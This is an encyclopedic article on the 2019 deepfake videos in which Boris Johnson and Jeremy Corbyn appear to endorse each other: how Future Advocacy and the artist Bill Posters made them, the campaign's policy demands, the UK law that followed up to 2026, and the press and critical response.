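# The 2019 deepfake videos of Boris Johnson and Jeremy Corbyn endorsing each other

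## How the two videos were made and released

On 12 November 2019, a month before the United Kingdom's general election, two videos appeared on Twitter in which Boris Johnson, the Conservative prime minister, and Jeremy Corbyn, the Labour leader of the opposition, appeared to endorse each other for prime minister. The videos were deepfakes, meaning video, audio or images made or altered with machine learning so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Future Advocacy, a London think tank with an interest in artificial intelligence, made them with the artist Bill Posters. They wanted to alarm the public about online disinformation (false or misleading material spread to deceive) and push politicians to regulate it. At the end of each video, the figure on screen says that he is a deepfake.

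Arguments over Brexit, Britain's departure from the European Union, continued throughout the campaign for the snap election on 12 December. Future Advocacy's first post contained only the words "Boris Johnson has a message for you" and an election hashtag, and a matching post introduced Corbyn. The Daily Dot (2019) reproduced both. Johnson's video begins with what sounds like his usual stump speech. The endorsement comes about 20 seconds in, according to Digital Trends (2019).

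The New European printed the fullest transcript. In it, the fake Johnson greets the "folks" watching, regrets that the country has been arguing about Brexit since 2016 (with "passion, vim, and vigour"), and says he wants to rise above the divide by endorsing his worthy opponent: "Only he, not I, can make Britain great again." He then compares himself to Odysseus, who in Homer tells the Cyclops that his name is Nobody, and reveals that he too is nobody, a deepfake. He warns that unregulated technology of this kind feeds misinformation and erodes trust, and sends viewers to Future Advocacy's website to help "rugby tackle deepfakes, not children". (In 2015 the real Johnson knocked over a ten-year-old boy in a game of street rugby in Tokyo.) He signs off with *castigat ridendo mores*, an old motto for comedy meaning roughly that it corrects manners by laughing at them.

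Corbyn's script works the same way, with his own catchphrases. In the lines City AM's *General Election 2019* (2019) quotes, he recalls his call for "a kinder, gentler politics", presents the endorsement as a blow against Parliament's toxic culture, and commends Johnson as a prime minister who works "for the many, not the few", Labour's slogan. His reveal is vaguer than Johnson's. He says, "I'm not even sure who I am," and Coda Story's *Deepfake videos of Boris Johnson and Jeremy Corbyn emerge* quotes him adding that he may be "one of the thousands of deepfakes on the internet".

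Both videos revealed at the end that they were fake. Future Advocacy's logo appeared only at that point, as a researcher noted in tweets that The Daily Dot collected. Critics objected because the endorsements themselves carried no label.

### The think tank and the artist

Areeq Chowdhury, the head of Future Advocacy's think tank, did much of the talking to the press. In the launch press release, Bill Posters' *‘Deep Fakes’ of UK Politicians Call for Policies to Combat Misinformation* (2019), he said the aim was to "use shock and humour to educate the public" and to pressure lawmakers.

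Posters had made deepfakes before. He was a former street artist with a long interest in propaganda, and according to Digital Trends' *Prophet or puppet-master?* he turned to digital work after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a British firm accused of mining Americans' personal data to target voters. He and another artist, Daniel Howe, built *Spectre*, an installation about what companies can do with such data, and showed it in 2019 at a documentary festival in Sheffield. Several deepfakes of celebrities accompanied it. The one that spread most widely showed Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, appearing to boast of one man's "total control of billions of people's stolen data".

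Vice's *This Deepfake of Mark Zuckerberg Tests Facebook’s Fake Video Policies* explained that the video was made from footage of a real address Zuckerberg gave in September 2017 about Russian interference in elections. Posters and Howe put their version on Instagram, which Facebook owned, shortly after Facebook had declined to remove a doctored video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi. This raised the question of whether the company would treat a fake video of its own chief executive the same way. Instagram said it would treat the clip like any other misinformation and hide it from recommendations if fact-checkers marked it false. Few people noticed the video at first, but by 12 June it had more than 30,000 views, Fortune (2019) reported, and people were discussing it widely on Twitter.

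The election videos used the same method as *Spectre* and the same supplier, the Israeli company Canny AI. It is less clear whether the same artists made them. The London Review of Books credited Howe alongside Bill Posters, but Posters thanked only the impressionist Darren Altman, Michelle Tylicki and Canny's two founders, and did not mention Howe.

### Video dialogue replacement

The makers of the Johnson and Corbyn videos used video dialogue replacement, a technique that keeps real footage of a speaker and generates new mouth movements to match a new voice recording. Most deepfakes in 2019 instead put one person's face on another person's body. The visual-effects site fxguide thought this difference was large enough to use the word "deepfake" only for face-swapping. fxguide's *CannyAI VDR; face replacement as a service* describes video dialogue replacement as giving the speaker a new version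 of his own face.

The more common political trick that autumn was the shallowfake, misleading footage made without machine learning, by ordinary editing such as cutting, slowing or relabelling. Prospect's *It's not male politicians who edited "deepfake" videos target* (2019) gave two examples: the Pelosi video, in which an editor had slowed her speech until she sounded drunk, and a television interview that the Conservatives had cut so that the Labour politician Keir Starmer seemed lost for words over Brexit, when he had answered in full. Mendoza (2019), in *The video of Boris Johnson endorsing Jeremy Corbyn as PM*, classed the Future Advocacy videos as shallowfakes too, because she expected a true deepfake to be undetectable, including its voice. That standard is too strict, since software generated the mouths, and an explainer in The Conversation from the same year allowed for deepfakes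 with a voice actor on the soundtrack.

Canny AI was two people in Tel Aviv, Omer Ben-Ami and Jonathan Heimann. According to fxguide's *Canny AI*, they had no political purpose when they started; Ben-Ami had been watching a Brazilian thriller badly dubbed into Hebrew and wanted the lips to match the new words. Their algorithm was proprietary, but they described enough of it, and of the earlier methods it drew on, for readers to follow how the election videos were made.

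The work began with a script and some footage. Business Insider's *Boris Johnson appears to endorse Jeremy Corbyn for prime minister* (2019) reported that the scripts drew on existing film of the two men, which would explain the many catchphrases. The software replaces the speaker's words but keeps his original body language, including his eye and head movements, so fxguide, after testing a later version of the service, advised editors to choose shots for the body language and ignore the words. When the fake Johnson leans towards the camera, the movement is presumably Johnson's own. The software also worked best on footage of one well-lit face talking to the camera with no hands passing in front of it, which is common in film of politicians.

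Altman, an impressionist from the TV show *Britain's Got Talent*, then voiced the scripts. In *BBC News embedded throughout making of ‘Partly Political’ Broadcast deep fakes*, Posters (2019) wrote of capturing "AV data" (video and sound) from the voice actor. The video mattered because Canny's system needed footage of a mouth forming the new words.

Canny then trained its network. Ben-Ami told Vice that the company used a scene of the target's face lasting 20 to 45 seconds and trained on it for 12 to 24 hours. For the Zuckerberg video, the engineers took an arbitrary 21 seconds from a seven-minute video, trained the algorithm on that and on footage of the voice actor talking, and rebuilt each frame so that Zuckerberg's face moved like the actor's. In the Johnson and Corbyn videos, the rebuilt area ran from the nose to the chin, according to The Big Issue's *Forget fake news*.

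Canny started from a 2017 University of Washington project that worked from sound alone. According to fxguide, a neural network turned recordings of Barack Obama's voice into a sequence of mouth shapes. The researchers synthesised the skin and teeth to go with each shape and blended the result into stock footage of Obama's head. Because a mouth often moves before any sound comes out, the network had to look ahead in the audio. The researchers used 14 hours of Obama recordings. Canny needed far less because its network could also learn from other faces. Ben-Ami recalled a side-on shot of Donald Trump with only about 60 frames to learn from, which was enough because the network had already been trained on many other lips from that angle.

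The last stage was post-production, which included lip-sync checks and visual effects. The hard part is hiding the join between generated and real skin. Chowdhury told Coda Story that people trying to spot a deepfake should look around the edges of the face.

### The voice

Altman performed both voices, with no synthesis. Some reports mentioned "impressionists" in the plural, but Posters credited only him. His Corbyn was the weaker of the two impressions. The Big Issue thought it slightly gave away that the video was fake, and people on Twitter were harsher. *The artist behind the Boris Johnson and Jeremy Corbyn deepfakes* (Dawson, 2019) also found it less convincing than the Johnson. This may be partly because Johnson's real delivery is so theatrical that an exaggerated impression still passes. Corbyn's manner is flatter, which makes flaws in an impression easier to notice. The voice was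 also a weakness in the Zuckerberg video, which Vice called fairly realistic with the sound off.

Chowdhury regarded the voice as the last hurdle. He told The Big Issue that things would become "quite worrying" once forgers no longer needed an impressionist or a human in the process, which he thought was at least a few years away. Forgers could do without the impressionist sooner than he expected. *In Event of Moon Disaster* premiered at a film festival in Amsterdam on 22 November, ten days after the release. In it, Richard Nixon delivers a speech that his staff had prepared in case the Apollo 11 astronauts died. Canny AI did the face for this film too, but the voice came from Respeecher, a company in Kyiv. As fxguide described, Respeecher's software converts an actor's speech into someone else's voice, so the actor still had to perform the lines but didn't have to sound like Nixon. Voice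 cloning has since become cheap and common.

### How long it took

Published accounts of how long the work took look inconsistent. The Big Issue reported that the whole effort took six months and that recreating the faces took two. Dawson wrote of "several months". Posters wrote that he and his team had worked with BBC journalists for four weeks.

These figures mostly measure different things. Counting back six months from the release gives mid-May, before the Zuckerberg video had made Posters well known, so that figure probably counts from the first conversations. The two months of work on the faces began in anticipation of a winter election, and must have started well before MPs voted for one on 29 October. The four weeks refer to the BBC's filming. They are hard to reconcile with the rest of the timeline, because Posters said the script-writing and voice recording were documented in that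 month, and the final mouth movements could not be made until Altman had performed the lines. The earlier work on the faces may have been testing.

If Canny's networks trained in a day or less, computing can have taken up very little of the six months. People spent the time writing, choosing footage, performing and correcting. Chowdhury told The Big Issue that the project had given him "a bit of hope to be honest because it took us so long". On the day of the release, however, he had told Coda Story that a small think tank could now do a job that once needed a Hollywood production company, and that everyone would soon be able to do it.

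### The BBC and the size of the audience

The BBC journalist Catrin Nye followed the production for the *Victoria Derbyshire* programme, a morning current-affairs show, which broadcast her ten-minute report at 10am on the day of the release. Some coverage described the BBC as a co-producer. Business Insider wrote that Future Advocacy had produced the Johnson video "for" the programme, and Mendoza wrote that Nye had teamed up with the think tank to make both videos. But Nye tweeted that she had been behind the scenes, and the BBC's *The fake video where Johnson and Corbyn endorse each other* attributed the work to Future Advocacy and Posters. The BBC most likely had early and close access to someone else's stunt and timed its report to the launch.

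That access suited Posters, who wanted the public to see how such a video is made. He wrote that there was "so much hyperbole and fear" around deepfakes and conceded that political campaigns were not actively using them. A viewer of the broadcast wrote in JOMEC's *Deepfake political ads not as disturbing as the real thing* that Future Advocacy explained the fakery throughout.

The one large audience figure that Posters gave was for a three-minute version of the BBC's report, which Posters said had more than half a million views on Instagram alone by 13 November. Those viewers were watching a news report about a fake, under a caption whose second word was "fake". The figure shows that the campaign got attention, but not how many people saw the endorsement by itself on Twitter or stopped watching before the reveal.

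### Were they the first?

In the press release, Bill Posters claimed that nobody had released deepfakes of candidates during an election before. Vice's *Deepfake of Boris Johnson Wants to Warn You About Deepfakes* reports a narrower claim from the makers, that they were the first and only people releasing deepfakes of "these politicians" during an election cycle.

The narrow version of the claim is plausible, but the broad one is doubtful. CTV News reported that a YouTube user in Canada had posted deepfakes of the Conservative leader Andrew Scheer in June 2019, including one that put his face on the comedian Pee-wee Herman in an old anti-drugs advertisement. Canada voted that October, but the formal campaign opened only in September, so Future Advocacy could say that this was not yet a live election. In Spain, a channel called FaceToFake turned the leaders of the main parties into characters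 from the 1980s television series *The A-Team*. The Local wrote about the video just after the general election of 10 November, which was two days before the British release. If FaceToFake posted it before the polls closed, the broad version is false.

Both of those were comic face-swaps that nobody would take for a statement by the politician. In September, an Italian satirical television show had gone further with a deepfake of the former prime minister Matteo Renzi making a rude gesture at his opponents. According to the London Review of Books, some people who saw the clip out of context thought it was real. Italy was not holding a general election at the time. The British videos seem to have been new in showing candidates, in the middle of a campaign, delivering a plausible-looking political message that they had never given.

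Future Advocacy is now a consultancy led by its chief executive, Olly Buston. It designs research and advocacy campaigns for clients such as the Elton John AIDS Foundation. It still advertises the videos as its best-known use of AI in its own campaigning, saying that in 2019 "we broke the internet with our creative deep fakes".

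## What the campaign asked for, and what British law has done since

Future Advocacy wanted Parliament to legislate on deepfakes but did not present a draft law at the launch. Instead, it argued for action and listed problems to solve. Posters backed both the argument and the list, and added his own demands, mostly about personal data.

### The argument for the videos

People trust a recording more than a report of what someone said. A convincing fake harms the person it shows and also gives everyone a reason to doubt later recordings. In the press release on Bill Posters' website, Chowdhury warned that deepfakes could "totally undermine trust in audiovisual content". He said politicians had heard "endless warnings" about online disinformation and had responded by asking technology companies to do more.

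He objected to this on principle, because voters can remove politicians who write bad election rules but not a company's executives. "Protecting democracy should be the priority of politicians," he told Digital Trends. Events in autumn 2019 supported his argument. Facebook had just decided to let politicians run paid adverts containing lies, while Twitter had announced a ban on all political advertising. These opposite rules for the same election came from the companies rather than British lawmakers.

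Future Advocacy tried shock and humour because reports and committee hearings had not produced a law. At the time, a good deepfake still took a small team months and needed an impressionist. If Parliament acted then, it could have rules in place before forgers learned to work quickly and cheaply. Using the two party leaders also gave politicians a selfish reason to care. The artist Bill Posters wrote that misinformation threatened everyone's rights, "including the rights of those in positions of power".

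Chowdhury exaggerated the inaction somewhat. In April 2019 the government had published a white paper, *Online Harms*, proposing a regulator for social media, though this had not become law by November. A government advisory body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, had also looked at deepfakes and thought legislation would not be enough without screening tools and digital literacy programmes, according to the European Science-Media Hub's *Deepfakes, shallowfakes and speech synthesis* (2019).

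Parliament had dissolved on 6 November, six days before the release, so there were no MPs to lobby. At best, the videos could influence what the parties promised and what the next Parliament did.

### The four challenges

City AM printed the four challenges that Future Advocacy published with the videos. The first was detecting deepfakes, both as people upload them and after they have spread.

The second was the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine footage as fake once people know that convincing fakes exist. The American law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term in *Deep Fakes*. For example, a minister secretly filmed taking a bribe could say the film is a deepfake. Chesney and Citron saw that teaching the public about deepfakes makes this excuse more plausible, which is a problem for any awareness campaign.

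Future Advocacy asked what limits regulation should place on making deepfakes and whether anyone could enforce them. It also asked about damage limitation, meaning how to deal with the fakes that got through anyway and whose job that was.

Much of this depends on detection. A regulator can't enforce a ban on deepfakes if it can't identify them, and a journalist rebutting a false claim that footage is a deepfake needs some way to show that it is real. Ministers used a version of this point in 2026 as a reason not to legislate.

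Future Advocacy planned to use the videos to crowdsource policy ideas, so it phrased its item on regulation as a question. That was reasonable for a small think tank in 2019, when nobody had a good answer, but it left the campaign with no specific demand to put to Parliament.

### What Posters wanted

Posters was more concerned about data. He described making the videos as taking the politicians' "biometric data", and he wanted stronger controls on personal data as well as on new technology. He told Dawson that deepfakes were "kind of redundant" for politicians, because Facebook already let them target chosen groups with false adverts.

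His most concrete demand was that the government make Facebook and Google ban micro-targeted advertising, meaning online advertising shown to small groups chosen using their personal data. Chowdhury also mentioned micro-targeted political adverts, but only as one of several things that updated laws should protect people from.

Posters argued that Parliament only had to apply its own findings, and he named two inquiries. The House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee had begun investigating fake news in 2017. Its final report, in February 2019, called for a compulsory code of ethics for technology companies, enforced by an independent regulator, and for clear labels showing who was behind online political adverts. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, had investigated political uses of personal data, including the Cambridge Analytica affair. Her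 2018 report recommended a statutory code of practice for campaigns that use personal data, and an "ethical pause" before such techniques spread further.

Posters found it "staggering" that none of this had changed the law "after 3 years". The inquiries had begun about three years before, but the committee had made its final recommendations only nine months earlier. The complete ban he wanted also went further than either report. Adopting every recommendation would have done little about synthetic video, because both inquiries dealt mainly with data, advertising and platforms.

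### The law in 2019

The main law against lying about candidates was, and still is, section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983. *Second reading briefing*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, summarises it as an offence of making false statements about a candidate's character or conduct to affect the election result. The statute says "personal character or conduct", and judges have read "personal" as excluding purely political claims. The section has still been enforced against an MP. In 2010 an election court stripped Labour's Phil Woolas of his seat over leaflets that accused his Liberal Democrat opponent of courting Muslim extremists.

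Parliament wrote section 106 with printed leaflets in mind, and Full Fact thinks it unclear whether a deepfake would count as a false statement. The Johnson and Corbyn videos would probably not break the section either way, because endorsing a rival is a political act, the makers were not trying to change who won either man's seat, and they said at the end of each video that it was fake. The section also bans anyone from helping one candidate by falsely announcing that another has withdrawn. The fake Johnson comes close to this when he backs Corbyn, but he never says that he is standing down.

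Data protection law, which Parliament had updated in 2018, fitted Posters' complaint better. It requires anyone who processes personal data to do so lawfully, fairly and transparently. Ministers still count it among Britain's protections against deepfakes, according to a written answer of April 2026 on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records (*Elections*, 2026). But the 2018 Act has exemptions for journalism and art, and Posters could probably have relied on them.

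### Imprints and the Online Safety Act

The first relevant change was the Elections Act 2022, which requires digital campaign material to carry an imprint naming whoever promoted it and anyone they promoted it for. The rule covers paid political adverts from anyone, but for unpaid posts it applies mainly to parties, candidates and registered campaigners. A think tank posting satire on its own Twitter account would most likely fall outside it.

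An imprint would have addressed one complaint, that Future Advocacy's logo appeared only at the end of the videos, but it would not have identified the footage as fake. According to Full Fact's briefing, parties and candidates still have no legal duty to label political material they have altered with AI.

The Online Safety Act 2023 then made it an offence to send a message that the sender knows to be false, without a reasonable excuse, intending it to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to a likely audience. Future Advocacy said it wanted to shock people, but a prosecutor would struggle to show that it intended to harm anyone with joke videos that reveal they are fake before they end.

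The Act also placed duties on social media companies, but politicians disagree about what it does. The Labour MP Emily Darlington complained in PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Racing To Tackle AI Deepfakes Ahead Of The Next Elections* that the Electoral Commission has no real remit online and that the Online Safety Act "doesn't cover elections". In the written answer of April 2026, the minister said that companies must tackle digital impersonation where it amounts to an existing offence, including false statements about candidates. That is correct but doesn't help much, because the duty depends on section 106, and nobody is sure that section 106 covers deepfakes. According to Full Fact's *Upgrade the Online Safety Act*, the Commons science committee concluded that Parliament had not designed the Act to deal with misinformation.

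Parliament moved much faster on sexual deepfakes. The 2023 Act made it a crime to share them. Mishcon de Reya's *The impact of deepfakes on the UK general election* (2024) describes how a bill to criminalise making them ran out of time before the 2024 election. Parliament passed that offence in 2025. Posters had told Dawson that people really needed to focus on the exploitation of women in deepfake pornography. So the clearest change in British law since 2019 concerns a problem that Posters raised in interviews but not in the two videos.

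None of this looks like a result of the campaign, because the work was already under way. The government had promised digital imprints in May 2019. The Online Safety Act grew out of the *Online Harms* white paper of April 2019, and the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had been reviewing the communications offences since 2018. The videos may have added a little pressure, but the dates rule out a larger effect.

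### The George Freeman video

In October 2025 a fake video spread on social media in which George Freeman, a Conservative MP and former science minister, announced that he was joining Reform UK, a rival party on the right. He later described it to the Commons, in a speech that Parallel Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026) reprints. It showed him in his Westminster office in his usual tank top, waving his hands and saying that his party had let the country down. He said his constituents were "deeply confused".

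This is the closest real case to the 2019 videos. It too showed a politician siding with his opponents, but it did not reveal that it was fake, and no think tank was behind it. Freeman went first to Meta, which owns Facebook and told him that the video broke none of its guidelines. Meta's response is a strong example for Chowdhury's argument that companies should not be left to write these rules.

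Freeman then went to the police. Luck reports in *Democracy in the age of deepfakes* that they told him the video was not illegal. Freeman, however, told MPs that the police took him seriously and, together with the Crown Prosecution Service, encouraged him to bring a test case. He said he would have had to argue convincingly that he was suffering psychological damage, and he did not want his constituents to hear that he couldn't take a joke.

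He didn't name the offence. It was presumably the false communications offence or something near it, though that offence depends on the harm the sender intended, not the harm the victim suffered. Section 106 would have been a poor fit because no general election was under way. This is why Darlington wants the rules to apply all year. In a speech reprinted by Parallel Parliament, she said that Meta leaves such material up partly because it appears outside an election period.

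If a deepfake with no disclosure that it was fake did not lead to a prosecution, the Johnson and Corbyn videos would not have led to one either, even under the laws of 2025. The Good Law Project, a legal pressure group, had already complained in July 2024, in its campaign *Deepfakes threaten UK elections*, that prosecutors' guidance on political deepfakes fell "woefully short".

Freeman now wants a law against stealing anyone's identity, politician or not. He points to Denmark, where legislators have worked on giving people a form of copyright over their own body, face and voice. Posters was asking for something similar when he talked about biometric data. This kind of law is also the most likely to have covered the 2019 videos, since a right over one's own face doesn't depend on whether the audience was fooled. But the Danish proposal exempts parody and satire, and a British version would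 probably do the same.

### The Representation of the People Bill

The government's elections bill, best known for lowering the voting age to 16, gave MPs an opportunity to act. It also tightens donation rules and extends imprint requirements. When MPs first debated the bill, on 2 March 2026, Full Fact warned in a briefing that it did not address political deepfakes at all. Closing the debate, Samantha Dixon, then the minister responsible, conceded that misinformation "needs to be addressed more forcefully", according to Parallel Parliament.

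Full Fact asked the government to say whether offences such as section 106 cover synthetic video, and to amend them if they do not. It also wanted campaigners who alter a political figure's voice or image to have to add a clear marker naming the promoter and stating that the content is digitally altered. According to Luck's article, the charity called for deepfakes of politicians to be a crime, but the briefing does not go that far.

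The marker would have been a problem for Future Advocacy if the rule treated it as a campaigner, because the joke in the videos depended on delaying the reveal that they were fake. Full Fact wants any change to the offences to protect satire, so the effect on videos like these would depend largely on the drafting.

Full Fact (2026) also helped MPs table amendments on official guidance, a public library of political adverts and a procedure for serious incidents during elections. The government was willing to add new subjects to the Bill. Hansard's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026) for 2 September, for example, opens with a minister's clause against party donations in cryptoassets.

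The Bill then went to the House of Lords, where peers were still scrutinising it on 26 November, when Kambo (2026) reviewed its remaining gaps in *Loose ends*. One amendment is close to Posters' demand on advertising. Britain has long banned political adverts on television and radio, and *Lord Doyle's amendment, After Clause 73* (UK Parliament) would extend the ban to online video and audio services such as YouTube. It would cover political adverts, targeted or not, but not commercial micro-targeting. The Lords had not considered it by late November. It would have covered the Johnson and Corbyn videos only if someone had paid to run them as adverts.

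On 30 November several peers called for an outright ban on AI-generated fakes of politicians and candidates. The Labour peer Ayesha Hazarika cited Freeman's case and a fake video from Ireland's 2025 presidential election, in which Catherine Connolly, who went on to win, appeared to withdraw. *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that the government refused, saying there is no "reliable" way to tell whether AI made a piece of content.

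That is a real difficulty for platforms. According to Mishcon de Reya, X, formerly Twitter, declined to remove a faked recording of Keir Starmer abusing his staff because it could not prove the recording was fake. The same difficulty is a weaker objection to a law about false statements. A court hearing Freeman's case would need to know whether he had defected, which he could settle by testifying, and the forger's choice of software would matter little.

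Before the 2024 election, Matthew Feeney of the Centre for Policy Studies, a right-leaning think tank, urged governments to "police the content rather than the technology" by updating existing laws (*Tech Policy Expert Calls for Law Overhaul to Combat Deepfakes*, Infosecurity Magazine). He opposed a ban on deepfakes, partly because it would miss harmful fakes made without AI. Unless it exempted satire, a broad ban would also have covered both of Future Advocacy's videos, even though they reveal that they are fake.

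In early December 2026 the Bill was still before Parliament, and section 106 still made no mention of deepfakes.

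## How the press and critics responded

The videos got a lot of coverage for a small think tank's campaign. The press list that Bill Posters published includes The Sun, the Daily Mail, CNN and Mashable. RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, also carried the story. The Daily Dot reported that the word "deepfake" trended on Twitter.

Most outlets repeated Future Advocacy's warning largely as written. City AM printed a long statement from Chowdhury and quoted no critic. In a tweet that JOMEC reproduced, the actor Stephen Fry predicted that such fakes would only get harder to detect and urged people to support Future Advocacy.

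How convincing the videos were seems to have depended on who was watching. Richard Forno, an American cybersecurity expert at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, told Digital Trends that "the average person would probably believe them", though he was guessing. Vice's reporter, also American, said they had hardly ever watched either politician and thought the figures could have been the real men.

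People who knew the politicians' voices were harder to fool, and many laughed at the Corbyn video. Computer Weekly's *Deepfake it until you make it* compared the fake Corbyn to the playwright Alan Bennett standing in for the comedian David Walliams in a sketch. James Meek, in the London Review of Books, called both videos "eerily good", though not quite indistinguishable from genuine clips.

Viewers who missed the flaws might still have noticed that the message was absurd, though absurdity was a less reliable clue than usual in November 2019. JOMEC's writer pointed out that a week earlier two former Labour MPs, Ian Austin and John Woodcock, had endorsed Johnson over Corbyn. The same writer found Johnson's genuine campaign film, in which he complains that he can't get a Thai curry delivered to Downing Street, at least as strange as the fakes.

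### Fuelling the problem

Computer Weekly joked that the chances of deepfakes poisoning the election were "probably a lot higher now" because a think tank had made some. It pointed to the Telegraph, which had shared a clip under a headline beginning "Jeremy Corbyn urves voters to back Boris Johnson for prime minister". The headline identified the clip as a deepfake only in its last words. The clip was the fifth result on YouTube for a search on the two men's names, so people skimming the results could easily have missed those words. The headline also left out Johnson's endorsement of Corbyn, and Computer Weekly suspected bias, since the Telegraph had been paying Johnson £275,000 a year.

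The Telegraph chose its own headline, but the makers had released two separate clips, so anyone could share one without the other. Only people who saw both would have seen that the parties were treated equally. A single film with both endorsements would have been harder to use to one party's advantage.

Others objected to the whole idea. One Twitter user likened it to setting off a nuclear weapon to show the danger of proliferation. The Evening Standard reported that some commentators thought the stunt undermined faith in video generally.

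Vice asked Posters why he kept making deepfakes if he feared a misinformation crisis. He answered that he wanted to "subvert them for social and artistic purposes", and that he would probably stop once politicians passed adequate laws. Vice gave him some credit because his Zuckerberg video had forced Facebook to take a position on satire and misinformation. That is decent evidence that a provocation can make a company respond, but little evidence that it can move a parliament. In his reply, Posters also didn't address any harm done before such laws pass.

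Meek had a better answer to Computer Weekly. He wrote that people who fear deepfakes assume the public is so sceptical of politicians that it will trust a fake over the real politician's denial. He accepted that many people would, but thought most of them were people who believe conspiracy theories without any video. Johnson or Corbyn could have denied the endorsement in one sentence and newspapers would have printed it, so there was little risk that many voters would go on believing the endorsements were real.

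The complaint about faith in video is harder to answer. Meek himself thought the liar's dividend was perhaps the biggest danger deepfakes posed to elections at that stage. He gave the example of Gabon, where opponents of the absent president, Ali Bongo, claimed that his new year's message was a deepfake. Doubts about the video became a pretext for a coup, although no one had proved that it was fake.

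The philosopher Adrienne de Ruiter observed in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (2021) that honestly announcing a fake can itself weaken trust, because people learn that footage can be altered in ways they would never notice unless the maker admitted it. By that reasoning, the reveal in the Johnson video corrects viewers' beliefs about him but also gives them reason to doubt later videos.

The Daily Dot noted that people were already calling verifiably real footage fake, and found a tweet from the day before the release insisting that another video "has to be a #deepfake, right??" The two joke videos probably added little to this doubt about real footage.

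### Shallowfakes and pornography

Some critics thought Future Advocacy had picked the wrong danger, though they did not object to its method. Martin Moore, who wrote *Democracy Hacked*, a book on digital threats to elections, told Prospect on the day of the release that there was "still a way to go" before deepfakes became a real electoral problem. He was more worried about shallowfakes and the many other problems the internet causes for elections.

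Evidence for his view soon emerged in the campaign. CNN's *Boris Johnson's party shares misleading video* (2019) reported that the Conservatives had posted their edited interview with Keir Starmer on 5 November, a week before the deepfakes appeared. Meek wrote that they did not apologise for it. On 18 November, Full Fact's *Digitally altered Diane Abbott video* (2019) covered a clip that put the Labour politician Diane Abbott in clown makeup and gave her spoof subtitles. It said the only deepfakes Full Fact had seen in the election so far were intended to warn people about deepfakes.

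Meek explained that misleading edits are hard to deal with because they take very little skill and because all video is edited, so anyone who complains about a cut has to argue over what a fair cut would have been. Software that detects generated faces, which was first on Future Advocacy's list of challenges, would not help with the Starmer clip.

Chowdhury's best reply, made to The Big Issue, was that laws are slow to catch up with technology, so people need to think about what will be happening in five or ten years. On this view, the absence of malicious deepfakes in 2019 was a reason to start legislating then. That is sensible advice for a government, but a less convincing reason to warn voters about deepfakes a month before polling day, when the misleading clips they were likely to see came from ordinary editing software.

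The other half of the objection concerned the harm deepfakes did to women. Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that tracked deepfakes, had counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, almost double the previous year's number, and 96% of them were pornographic. According to Prospect, all the pornographic ones targeted women, 99% of whom worked in entertainment. Some of the videos had more than a million views each on Pornhub, which had promised in February 2018 to remove them. People without public profiles were also targeted, and Prospect gave the example of Noelle Martin, an Australian who was 18 when someone put her face into pornographic videos.

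Vice also complained that this abuse got far less attention than the "still largely hypothetical" political use. The philosopher Claire Benn draws the same contrast in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, though she is writing about public debate in general, not these videos.

Deeptrace's figure counts videos, so it doesn't measure harm and couldn't show that political deepfakes would stay rare. But it is hard to dispute as a guide to whom deepfakes were hurting in 2019, and the makers of the election videos didn't dispute it. Posters agreed that people most needed to focus on the exploitation of women, and Dawson reported that Posters hoped the election videos would also lead to a crackdown on pornographic clips. Chowdhury told The Big Issue that pornographic clips earned their makers money, which gave them a reason to make more, and he suggested compensating victims.

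None of this was in the four challenges that City AM printed. The makers could have mentioned this use of the technology in the scripts, although they could hardly have demonstrated it without committing the abuse themselves, and the faces of two party leaders were always going to get on the news.

### The Canary's complaint

Kerry-Anne Mendoza, writing for the left-wing news site The Canary (2019), thought the videos weren't frightening enough. She wrote that the Corbyn voice was so bad that viewers might fall into "a false sense of security" about deepfakes. She blamed this on the makers, who she said had produced shallowfakes and called them deepfakes.

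Mendoza's definition relied on generative adversarial networks, in which one machine-learning model generates forgeries and another is trained to detect them, until the second model fails. She concluded that a real deepfake "looks and sounds just like the real thing". But the forgeries only have to get past the second model, and a human viewer may notice things it missed. Her own article later lists signs that give a deepfake away, such as blurring in the face, a change of skin tone around its edges, and double chins or eyebrows, and this list would be pointless if deepfakes were undetectable by definition.

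The technique doesn't fit her label of "shallowfake" either. The Pelosi video, one of her examples, contained no generated footage, whereas Canny AI's software generated the mouths. De Ruiter counts two methods as deepfake technology: swapping faces, and making one person's face follow another's expressions. Both use machine learning to produce realistic footage of things that did not happen as shown. Video dialogue replacement is close to the second, and Posters was right when he told Coda Story that it was a type of deepfake.

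However, Mendoza's worry about complacency doesn't depend on the label. Someone who laughed at the Corbyn video could well have decided that fakes are easy to spot. When Coda Story brought up the quality of current deepfakes, Chowdhury asked, "how good does it need to be before we start regulating it?" That works as an argument to politicians, who can be told that the technology will improve, but it does less for a viewer who saw one clip and moved on.

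The Daily Dot reported speculation on Twitter that the makers had avoided a more realistic voice in case the videos went viral. Nothing suggests that they did. A more convincing fake would have answered Mendoza's criticism, but it would also have done more damage if someone had removed the ending.

### Labels and the late reveal

On the day of the release, a Twitter user called dr elmyra, who studied deepfakes and their use in pornography, pointed out that anyone could cut off the reveal and be left with an unmarked endorsement, because Future Advocacy's logo appeared only at that point. She doubted that the logo would help much even if it stayed in, because the name "Future Advocacy" is generic enough to belong to a real political advertiser. She also thought the exaggerated Johnson would fool people, because he "always sounds like that".

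The launch tweets carried no label either. Future Advocacy posted again that day, with the Corbyn clip attached, to say that it had released deepfakes. Followers of the account could therefore see the label, but people who received a copy of the video from a friend would not have had it.

There seems to be no documented case of either video circulating without its reveal. Something similar has happened to other clips, including the Renzi satire. In early 2021, visual-effects artist Chris Ume and impersonator Miles Fisher posted deepfakes of Tom Cruise on an account named DeepTomCruise. The account name showed that the videos were fake, but some viewers believed them when they spread elsewhere, according to Ajder and Glick (2021), in *Deepfake Tools of the Trade*. People can also mistake edited spoofs for real footage. BOOM's *Spoof Video Shared As Real Footage Of Boris Johnson Being Grilled*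 dealt with a clip that the campaign group Led By Donkeys had assembled from a British police drama. The accident dr elmyra described was therefore likely, even if it didn't happen to the Johnson and Corbyn videos.

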